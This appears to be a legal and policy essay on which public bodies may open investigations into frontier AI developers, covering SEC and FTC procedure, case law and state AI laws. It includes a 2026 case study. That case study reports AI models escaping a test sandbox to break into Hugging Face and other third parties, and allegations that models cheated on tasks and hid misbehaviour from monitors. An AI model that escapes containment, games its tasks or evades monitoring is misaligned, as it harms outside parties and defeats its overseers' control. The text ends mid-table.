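# Who should have authority to open an investigation into an AI developer

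## What it means to open an investigation

An investigation into an AI developer is an inquiry in which a public body tries to establish what a company or its systems did, and can legally compel answers. The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define them by the computing power they use in training, or by revenue or spending. Much of the information an outsider would want is held inside the company, including test results, internal messages, and logs of what a model did before someone shut it down. Before a government can obtain that material, someone must have the authority to open an inquiry and demand it.

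Lawmakers have given the authority to open an investigation to different people. In some places a single official decides, such as a state attorney general; in others, agency staff decide or a board votes. Other rules limit this discretion. A whistleblower's complaint may force a review, independent experts may refer a case, or a threshold set in advance, such as a number of deaths, may start the inquiry automatically. Older agencies that oversee stockbrokers and advertisers have written down the usual steps of an inquiry, and knowing these steps makes it easier to compare the arrangements.

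### From the first tip to the closing letter

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US securities markets. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), an inquiry can start from a tip, a newspaper article, a whistleblower or a referral from another body. Staff sort the complaints and pass the credible ones to an investigating team. An investigation into an AI developer might instead start from a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. Statutory definitions of the term vary, but it refers to events such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model.

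The team may then open a "matter under inquiry". The bar is deliberately low because the aim is only to learn enough to judge whether a full investigation would be worth the staff time. Staff ask questions, request documents and invite people to interviews. They should normally close the matter or convert it into an investigation within sixty days. Before converting it, they look more closely at whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, how much harm is involved and whether the conduct is still going on. An associate director or unit chief approves both the opening and the conversion.

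An SEC investigation does not by itself let the staff compel anyone to testify or produce documents. To do that, they need a formal order of investigation, which names the people who may issue subpoenas in the case. The staff write a memo explaining why they need the order, the enforcement director's office reviews the memo, and the commissioners decide whether to approve the order. The order is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

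At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, the commissioners take the equivalent step by passing a resolution. Once they have authorized compulsory process (legally enforceable demands for documents, data or testimony), any one of them may sign a subpoena (FTC, 2025). In consumer protection cases, the agency uses a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it can issue before any lawsuit. The demand can also require the recipient to write reports and answer questions, which could matter a good deal with an AI developer because the important fact may not be in any existing document.

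Suppose a former employee says that managers at a frontier developer rewrote a safety test after a model failed it. Before formally opening an investigation, investigators can ask for the original results, and the company can send them, send a flattering summary, or decline. *An Offer You Can't Refuse*, an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra, raises the question of whether a request is truly voluntary if declining it leads to a formal investigation. Even so, the company can choose how to respond until the investigation formally opens.

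Formally opening an investigation makes it riskier for a company to refuse to hand over documents, but it doesn't guarantee that the agency will get them. If the company ignores a subpoena, the SEC or the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it defies that order.

Securities law gives brokers and investment advisers a standing duty to provide certain records to the SEC on request, without a subpoena. A statute that put a similar duty on frontier AI developers would make formally opening an investigation less important, at least for the records the statute covered.

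Most investigations end quietly. When SEC staff find no case, they write a short closing memo and usually send the company a termination letter, which tells the company that they have finished but doesn't clear it. If staff intend to recommend charges, they normally send a "Wells notice" first, so the company can respond before the commissioners decide. The FTC may sue, or bring a case before its own administrative judge, once it has "reason to believe" that someone has violated the law. It may also settle without the company admitting anything.

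### Violations and causes

All of this describes an enforcement investigation, which is meant to establish whether someone broke the law. A safety inquiry, like the one an accident investigation board conducts after a plane crash, is meant to establish why something happened and how to prevent a repeat. An enforcement agency can reasonably pass over an incident in which nobody seems to have broken a rule, but the same incident may deserve a safety inquiry. If a model escaped its test environment at a company that had followed every rule, that might be the incident most worth understanding, since it would suggest that the rules were inadequate.

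US agencies can already compel companies to provide information without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file written reports, including for broad studies with no law enforcement purpose. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that allows the executive branch to gather information for national defense. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department was requiring AI companies to report safety test results, apparently using this power. It did so under an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

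### What the courts allow

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), an agency has needed to know very little before it may demand documents. The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and a trade association to stop certain pricing and marketing practices, and had accepted their reports of compliance. A little over four years later, in September 1947, it demanded much more detailed reports, though it had no evidence of a new violation. Two of the companies refused, arguing that the Commission was on a fishing expedition.

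Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, was willing to assume that it was. Courts can't go fishing, because they exist to decide disputes. An agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or because it wants to be sure that nobody is violating it. The subject must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must bear on the inquiry. Jackson left room for judges to stop extravagant demands. (One company had worried that the FTC might make car manufacturers file actual cars.)

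An agency with jurisdiction over a frontier developer does not have to wait for an accident or a leaked memo before opening an investigation. The requirement most likely to be hard to meet is that the investigation fall within the agency's authority. The FTC can clearly investigate whether a company deceived customers about the safety of its product, but a consumer protection law would probably be harder to apply to a dangerous model that the company had neither sold nor advertised.

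*Morton Salt* also allows the FTC to use information from its studies in enforcement. The companies argued that the FTC could use section 6 reports only for general economic surveys, but the Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the Commission to use what it learns for any of its duties, including checking whether a company has obeyed an order. A developer answering an FTC study about the causes of an incident would therefore have reason to let its lawyers write the answers. An inquiry that depends on candor needs some explicit limit on how enforcers may use what people tell it.

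*Morton Salt* does not require an agency to investigate, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) made it very hard for anyone else to force one to. Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs that it had never approved for executions. The FDA declined. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Eight justices joined Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, which held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The presumption expressly covers refusals to open investigations.

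Rehnquist reasoned that an agency choosing its cases has to weigh its budget, priorities and chances of winning, which it knows better than a judge does. He added that an agency coerces nobody when it does nothing, while an agency that acts gives a court a definite exercise of power to examine. He also compared a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive.

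Congress can override the presumption, and its choice of verb matters a good deal. Rehnquist distinguished *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, an earlier case about a statute that said the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. Judges could review the Secretary's refusal to sue in that case, because the law gave them a standard to apply. The food and drug statute only "authorized" investigations. A drafter who wants outsiders to be able to challenge inaction on AI has to write "shall" and specify when the duty applies.

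The Court left open a few other routes, such as challenging a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties, but they are narrow. As the Justice Department recounted in a later brief, an appeals court applied *Heckler* to dismiss a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action, and also rejected the abdication argument. A challenger also needs standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. According to the law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), the Supreme Court has severely limited standing to contest government inaction.

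As a result, a company that receives a demand can ask the agency to narrow it, or refuse and make its case to a judge, but people who think the agency should have sent a demand can seldom get a judge to hear them.

Companies rarely win these fights. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, notes that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena and almost never block one in advance. But even a hopeless objection gives a company more time, and the law has recently become more favorable to recipients. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with a religious nonprofit that had gone to federal court over a New Jersey demand for donor information. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court reasoned that the harm began when the state made the demand, even though the state could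 not enforce it without a court. That reasoning concerns the chilling of speech and association protected by the First Amendment. A developer asked for its safety test results would usually struggle to use it, unless it could show that the government was punishing it for something it had said.

### Two errors

Whoever has the power to investigate may fail to open a needed inquiry, or may open one for bad reasons, such as punishing a critic, hurting a friend's competitor or getting publicity. The Supreme Court conceded in *Heckler* that agencies might act without "sufficient vigor", and in *Morton Salt* it mentioned the fear of "harsh and overzealous action".

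When nobody opens a needed inquiry, the cause of an incident remains unknown. The developer may repeat the mistake, and competitors can't learn from it. Meanwhile, logs are lost and employees move on. The failure is also hard to notice because there is no case file, and outsiders can't tell whether an agency found nothing or never looked.

A badly motivated inquiry burdens its target first, and the FTC's recent dispute with Media Matters, a nonprofit media watchdog, gives some idea of how heavy that burden can be. Media Matters had reported that corporate advertisements on X were appearing next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the agency demanded, among much else, every study the group had conducted or commissioned on social media advertising, the data and code needed to replicate those studies, and the group's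 regular financial statements and budgets. Media Matters sued. A district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for speech, and the appeals court declined to suspend that ruling, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The FTC maintained that it needed the material to investigate collusive advertising boycotts. It withdrew the demand in April 2026, along with similar demands to two other groups, as Bloomberg Government reported in *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

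The dispute lasted eleven months, and the FTC never managed to enforce its demand. An episode like this also hurts the next inquiry, because a company with something to hide can claim, with some plausibility, that the agency is acting for political reasons. Still, Media Matters had a document to show a judge, which someone harmed because an inquiry never opened would not have had.

Capture and political turnover make both errors more likely. A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen through lobbying, hiring, a shared outlook or dependence on the industry for information. Political turnover means that an agency's leaders or priorities change after an election or a dismissal.

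A captured regulator may leave a dominant developer alone, but it may also investigate that developer's smaller rivals or the researchers who criticize it. After a change in leadership, new leaders can drop an inquiry into a political ally or start one into an opponent. They can also change who has the power to open investigations. In March 2025, new leadership at the SEC took away the enforcement director's power to approve formal orders of investigation and returned it to the commissioners. The law firm Davis Polk notes in *SEC updates its Enforcement Manual* that earlier administrations had delegated the power so that staff could issue subpoenas faster. The commissioners now have a tighter check on weak or abusive cases, but the added approval step can delay urgent ones.

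### Five questions for any design

Five questions bring out where a given arrangement is exposed to these errors. The SEC's procedure shows how they work.

| Question | The SEC's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | An associate director or unit chief opens the investigation; the commissioners approve the formal order. |
| On what information? | Tips, news reports, referrals, whatever companies volunteer, and the records that regulated firms must hand over. |
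| By what deadline? | About sixty days to close or convert a matter under inquiry; no stated deadline for the formal order. |
| Who can block it? | The associate director or unit chief, the enforcement director's office, or the commissioners. |
| Must anyone explain a refusal? | Staff record their reasons for closing a matter in an internal system. |

The sixty-day period is only guidance, which makes it a weak safeguard against neglect. The SEC states that the manual binds nobody at the Commission and gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. An outsider would also have difficulty learning that the sixty days had passed, because staff need the commissioners' agreement to tell a complainant, or even a member of Congress, whether an investigation exists.

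The last question bears on *Heckler*. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not with the presumption. He pointed out that federal law requires agencies to briefly state their grounds when they deny certain written requests, and he thought the FDA may well have owed the prisoners such a statement. The exceptions his colleagues had left open seemed to him to depend on these statements. A court can hardly decide that an agency refused for an unlawful reason if the agency never has to explain its refusal.

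## Decision by one official: attorneys general and the 2026 inquiries

In the United States, most public inquiries into AI developers have begun with a decision by one person. Every state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies in the state's name and can usually subpoena them before suing. Voters elect the attorney general in forty-three states.

The attorney general decides whether to open an inquiry, based on whatever information reaches the office, and faces no deadline. Nobody else in the office can block an inquiry the attorney general wants, and generally nobody has to explain a refusal to open one. Publicity also works differently than at the SEC. Florida's attorney general, for example, announced his investigation of OpenAI in a video on X.

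### Subpoenas and the three frontier AI laws

California's subpoena power is much older than the AI industry. Sections 11180 and following of the state's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, which enforces consumer protection law among other laws, and so can investigate most large companies that do business in California. Many other states grant subpoena power in their consumer protection statutes. Florida's, for example, lets enforcers issue subpoenas once they have reason to believe someone has violated the statute.

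Three states have also passed laws specifically about frontier developers. All three laws let the attorney general sue, but they differ on who receives the first report of an incident.

| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
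| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the department | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | State emergency agency and attorney general | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Negotiations over New York's bill reduced the attorney general's role. The original version would have given the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final version, developers report to the new office instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as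 covering both rulemaking and enforcement. The attorney general can still seek penalties, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut them to a tenth of their earlier size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's attorney general and emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

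The Illinois arrangement seems better for opening investigations, because the official who can act on an incident hears about it directly. In California, the attorney general has to rely on the emergency office to pass a report along, or on the press, a complainant or the company. This had no practical consequence in 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force and California's, which was, did not cover the year's best-known incident.

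### From Florida to the FTC

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced his investigation of OpenAI on April 9. TechSpot (2026) reported that he wanted to know whether the Chinese Communist Party could obtain OpenAI's data and systems. He also linked ChatGPT to child sexual abuse offenses and to encouragement of suicide, and said there were signs that it had helped the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University. He promised subpoenas and opened a criminal investigation the same month. By early June he had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. No state had sued OpenAI before, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

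On June 12, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Colorado was among the other states leading the inquiry. OpenAI replied that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would "engage constructively".

A month later, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and these had escaped the isolated test environment. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. Hugging Face published an account on July 16, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

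SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to California. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials who wanted to investigate had to rely on their general powers.

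In early August, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion. The letter alleged possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter cannot compel a company to hand anything over, but it makes lost logs much harder to excuse.

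Alabama, which had joined the letter, soon went further on its own. On August 24 its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena, citing what his office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes sixteen requests. Alabama asked for the name of every employee involved in the test, all documents about it, and a detailed description of the safety measures in place. It also asked for records of any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model and for notes that a model had reportedly left for future versions of itself.

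The subpoena cites an OpenAI blog post, Hugging Face's technical timeline and a Reuters article, all of which were public. Under the reasoning of *Morton Salt*, that is more than enough, so an attorney general can start without a whistleblower or a mandatory report. The subpoena also includes a request for the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Those employees may be the best witnesses an investigator could find, though some of them might not have wanted OpenAI to draw up the list.

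California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI around the start of September. He already had leverage over the company because he had helped clear its restructuring the year before in return for binding security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a blog summary of Politico's reporting, mentions an internal committee that must review each model's safety and security. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He justified it by saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models neither carry out nor enable cyberattacks, including during testing (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena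 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

By then the intrusion looked less like a single accident. OpenAI said in a September 30 update that it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties because its models had bypassed their security controls, may have impaired their online services, or had otherwise affected them badly.

The same day, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dated the opening to the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency had started before the OpenAI model went rogue, which means the inquiry opened by about mid-July. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore could not have caused the federal inquiry.

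Capelouto and Gold also reported that the probe covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The FTC has not explained why. An evaluator's files could be very useful to an investigator because they may contain results that a developer would prefer not to volunteer. But developers may share less with an evaluator that becomes a target. The outcome probably depends on whether the FTC treats METR as a witness or a suspect.

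The FTC sent the demands on October 14, after its commissioners authorized them, as such demands require. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands to Anthropic and OpenAI were each more than fifty pages long. The agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organizations later and to compel senior executives to testify.

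Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

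| Step | Who took it | Legal power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, April 9 | Florida's attorney general | Probably the state's deceptive practices statute | Almost a year after the Florida State shooting |
| Subpoena, June 12 | New York's attorney general, for 42 states | Probably state consumer protection laws | No single triggering event |
| Subpoena, August 24 | Alabama's attorney general | Section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, on deceptive trade practices | 34 days after OpenAI's announcement |
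| Investigation, about September 1; subpoena, September 30 | California's attorney general | Probably the Government Code | About six weeks; 71 days |
| Demands, October 14 | FTC | Civil investigative demands under the FTC Act | 85 days; about three months or more after the FTC opened its probe |

### Speed and independence

Alabama issued its subpoena within five weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The FTC, which already had an open investigation and far more experience with technology companies, took more than twice as long. One would expect this difference when an official can issue a subpoena without anyone else's vote. But one case can't establish that a single official is always faster than a commission, and the FTC was preparing much broader demands for two companies.

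Issuing a subpoena quickly does not necessarily get answers quickly. Nearly seven weeks after serving his subpoena, Bonta wrote in his complaint that the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations was still unknown, and he blamed the company's lack of transparency. Much of what the public learned in those months, including the notices to third parties, came from OpenAI.

The more important advantage is probably the number of attorneys general. If an AI company won over the leaders of a single national regulator, it could prevent any investigation. To get the same result from the states, it would have to win over dozens of separately chosen officials, in both parties, who gain little by protecting each other's friends. Even if Bonta had been reluctant to investigate a company whose restructuring he had recently approved, Alabama would still have issued its subpoena.

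Having fifty independent offices makes it unlikely that all of them will ignore a serious incident, but more likely that at least one will open an inquiry for bad reasons. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation of Media Matters in November 2023 over its reporting about advertisements on X, the same reporting behind the FTC demand that the watchdog later fought off. In April 2024 a federal district judge blocked Paxton's demand for documents as probable retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in May 2025. No colleague could have voted to stop Paxton at the start, so the check had to come from a court, almost five months later.

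When many offices can investigate, a developer may also face overlapping demands. By the middle of October OpenAI faced the joint subpoena from 42 states, separate subpoenas from Alabama and California on heavily overlapping subjects, and the FTC's fifty-page demand, as well as the Florida litigation. A company worth around a trillion dollars can afford to answer them all. The duplication is harder to justify if the few engineers who understand the incident have to spend the autumn explaining it to different sets of lawyers, or if a much smaller organization such as METR has to do the same.

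### Voters, donors and parties

An elected attorney general has a reason to investigate whatever voters are angry about. This is partly good, since voters might want someone to look into a frightening accident at an AI company, but it also favors cases with an obvious culprit that will attract press coverage. Florida announced its probe while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the 42-state subpoena came days after the company filed to do so. An investigation especially harms a company at such a moment, even if it finds nothing. There may have been good reasons for the timing, because a company about to take investors' money ought to disclose its legal risks, but it is hard to tell from the outside. Bonta's lawsuit came thirteen days after the November election, too late to influence it.

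The 2026 inquiries also followed companies' own disclosures. In July, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Both soon faced federal demands, and OpenAI faced state demands as well. A competitor that kept quiet about a similar accident would have given an attorney general nothing to cite. If officials mostly investigate what companies admit, companies have a reason to admit less, which is a strong argument for making incident reports mandatory.

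The best-known evidence on whether donations affect attorneys general's choice of cases comes from journalism. In a 2014 series for The New York Times, Eric Lipton described how lobbyists and corporate lawyers used campaign contributions and access at conferences to persuade attorneys general to drop investigations or settle on easier terms. In a much-discussed example from September 2013, a political committee supporting Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, accepted $25,000 from Donald Trump's foundation within days of her office saying it was reviewing a New York fraud lawsuit against Trump University. Her office took no action against Trump University. Bondi denied any connection, and a Florida prosecutor later found too little evidence to pursue a bribery complaint.

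Cases like these can't establish how often money changes a decision, but they illustrate why that would be hard to find out. An attorney general who declines to open an investigation seldom has to write down a reason, and there are usually several possible innocent ones, such as a staff shortage or another state taking the lead.

Party seems to have mattered less in 2026 than one might expect. Neither party has 42 attorneys general, so the June coalition must have included both. Republicans in Alabama and Florida and Democrats in California and New York all pursued OpenAI, though their emphasis differed. Uthmeier put China near the top of his list of concerns, while Bonta stressed whether the industry complied with California's laws. A company that one party favored and the other opposed would be a harder test, but OpenAI was apparently unpopular with both in 2026.

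### Old statutes, new accident

The state inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion mostly rest on laws against deceiving customers, which fit the case awkwardly. Hugging Face was not a customer whom OpenAI had misled about a product. One of the models involved had not been released, so nobody had bought it. To apply a deceptive practices statute to the intrusion, an attorney general has to connect it to something OpenAI told the public about its safety.

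Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated on tasks, hid their misbehavior from monitors and attacked third parties. He also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on deception. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and states have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids. The doctrine is flexible enough to reach an unreleased model, but that flexibility also makes it hard for a developer to know in advance what it forbids.

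The legal basis also affects what investigators look for. A lawyer building a deception case wants to compare what executives knew with what they told the public, which is why the FTC asked for marketing materials alongside incident records. A safety investigator would care more about how the test environment failed and whether other companies use the same design. Alabama's requests cover some of this, but they concern one company and don't commit the state to publishing what it learns. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is self-serving but valid in this respect, because other developers had similar accidents and a lawsuit against one company is a poor way to study them all.

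### A single national enforcer?

Some federal officials and members of Congress would like to take much of this authority away from the states. Under preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Federal Communications Commission asked in September 2025 whether it could use its own authority to preempt state AI laws, and Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, an executive order targeted state AI laws by putting states that did not comply at risk of losing broadband funding that Congress had approved, the trade publication Government Technology reported. An executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute, so a lasting change would have to come from Congress.

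One detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive incident reports. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets.

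There is a reasonable case for a single enforcer. A frontier model and the risks of testing it are usually the same in Alabama as in California. One well-funded federal office could hire people who can read a model's logs, which few states could do alone. It could also handle classified information, compare incidents across companies and make one demand where several states now make their own. Companies would have one set of rules to follow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, makes a familiar complaint about the alternative, describing an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

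State laws for frontier developers are more consistent than the word "patchwork" suggests. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois modeled its own on both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. If that is right, inconsistent rules are a fairly weak reason for preemption. Duplicated investigations are a better reason, but they come mainly from general consumer protection laws, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. Alabama could still have sent its subpoena if the Act had been in force. Bonta's nuisance claim might be more vulnerable, since OpenAI could argue that a court order dictating how it tests models is in effect a new obligation.

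The bill would also improve on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Its definition covers loss of control of a model, and the summary includes no requirement that anyone be killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion.

Congress could adopt uniform rules without creating a single national investigator, though people who argue for a single national enforcer often treat the two as one proposal. Trahan's bill would partly do this. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, and those who did could seek the same penalties as the US attorney general, up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer would face one set of duties, and a federal official who chose not to investigate an incident could not prevent a state from doing so. The drawback is that a hostile attorney general would also have a new federal law to enforce.

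## Decision by agency staff

An attorney general personally decides whether to investigate a company as prominent as OpenAI. At most large regulators, career employees make the first decision, and the agency's leaders may not hear about a case until much later. One reason is the volume of complaints. The SEC's enforcement division received more than 700,000 complaints, tips and referrals in fiscal year 2008, according to *Testimony of Elisse B. Walter Commission of SEC Before the U.S. House*, by one of its commissioners at the time. The five commissioners could not have read them all, so they let the staff open investigations and required approval only for subpoenas.

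### Written criteria and closing memos

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC's process for approving new investigations was too decentralized to ensure their quality. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2009) describes the written criteria the SEC adopted in response. Under these criteria, staff should first ask whether an investigation could substantially address the suspected misconduct, and then weigh the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of victims and investors' losses.

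These criteria make sense for fraud, but an AI agency would have to change them. If a model escapes its test environment but damages nothing, there are no victims or losses, so the case would rank below a small investment scam. The agency should probably also ask how much harm the same failure could do in a more capable model, and whether other developers test their models in the same way.

Supervisors provide the next check. An SEC investigative attorney answers to a branch chief, who answers to an assistant director, who answers to the associate director. The last check is the closing memo, which applies to decisions to drop a case.

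GAO had also complained that the SEC left inactive cases open, which made it harder to manage the active ones and was unfair to people no longer under investigation. The SEC then told its staff to close cases once it was clear that no charges would follow, and began listing every investigation at least five years old. Closures rose from 374 in fiscal 2007 to 1,355 in fiscal 2008, which suggests that nobody had worked on many of those cases for a long time. An AI agency may likewise announce that an investigation is open when nobody is working on it.

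### Who may approve an SEC subpoena

The SEC has changed its policy several times on how much subpoena power to give its staff. Until August 2009, the commissioners had to approve every formal order of investigation. GAO interviewed more than eighty front-line enforcement staff, and the investigative attorneys among them said approval had once been routine but could now take months. In one investigation of a suspected Ponzi scheme, a request went through several rounds of comments and took about five months to get onto the commissioners' agenda. A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so more people can lose money during a delay like this.

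Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme collapsed in December 2008 after the SEC repeatedly failed to catch it. The commissioners had not refused a request from staff for subpoena power, and the SEC's previous chairman said the staff had never asked for a formal order. People nonetheless often cite the case as a reason for giving staff the power to issue subpoenas.

GAO's interviews suggest one reason why staff might not ask. Attorneys described a slow internal review process that made people averse to risk. They also thought the commissioners disliked fining companies. One attorney recommended no penalty in a case where the company had offered to pay $1 million, because the attorney expected the commissioners to reject a penalty. A former commissioner disputed this account and blamed poor management of the staff. If the attorneys were right, an approval requirement can prevent investigations even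 when no commissioner votes against them.

In February 2009, the SEC's new chairman, Mary Schapiro, sped up the process by letting commissioners approve an order one after another without a meeting, or letting a single commissioner approve it as duty officer. In August the commissioners gave the director of enforcement the power to approve orders for a one-year trial. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to Director of Division of Enforcement* (2009) explains that this would speed up investigations because staff would not have to go to the commissioners for "routine functions". The director could still send them any case that seemed to need their attention. The director, Robert Khuzami, soon passed the power on to senior officers across the division.

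A year later the commissioners made the arrangement permanent. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to the Director of its Division of Enforcement* (2010) cites greater efficiency and continued good coordination with the agency's other divisions.

In February 2017, soon after President Trump first took office, Acting Chairman Michael Piwowar took the power from the senior officers, leaving it with the director alone. The 2009 rule stayed in place, so he did not need to issue a new one with published reasons. According to the law firm Burr & Forman, Acting Chair Allison Herren Lee restored the senior officers' power on February 9, 2021, saying that this would help staff act faster against ongoing fraud. Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Melissa Hodgman, a former associate director of the division, told Bloomberg Government (*SEC Enforcement Director Loses Obama-Era Subpoena Authority*,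 2025) that the Commission under Lee's successor, Gary Gensler, had already returned the power to the director.

On March 10, 2025, two Republican SEC commissioners outvoted the only Democrat and took the power back from the director as well, according to Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top*. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to Director of the Division of Enforcement* (2025) briefly explains that the commissioners wanted the agency to use its investigative resources in ways that more closely matched their priorities. A spokesman told Bloomberg Government that the division had worked without delegated authority for forty years, and that commissioners should have "the utmost insight" into cases. Elon Musk, whom the SEC had sued over his purchase of Twitter shares, had accused the agency of using subpoenas to harass him.

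Latham & Watkins' *SEC Revokes Enforcement Division’s Authority to Issue Formal Orders of Investigation* (2025) notes that the SEC treated the change as internal procedure and therefore skipped the usual public comment period. The rule took effect four days after the vote. If Congress wanted staff at an AI agency to keep subpoena power, it would have to write that power into the statute.

Wadhwa, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *What the SEC's Revocation of Delegated Authority Means for Investigations*, estimate that the director could grant a formal order in days, while the commissioners' process takes weeks. They also point out that the commissioners could always reconsider an order the director had issued. Since the 2025 change, staff have had to wait for the commissioners' agreement before sending a subpoena, which they could previously send unless the commissioners stepped in.

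### What the formal-order counts can show

Formal orders became much more common around the time of the 2009 change. The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from GAO, and Schapiro gave Congress the 2009 total. The 2013 figure comes from Morgan Lewis (2014), and the 2012 figure is calculated from the 20 percent increase it reports between those two years.

| Fiscal year | Formal orders | Who could approve them |
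|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 261 | Commissioners |
| 2005 | 272 | Commissioners |
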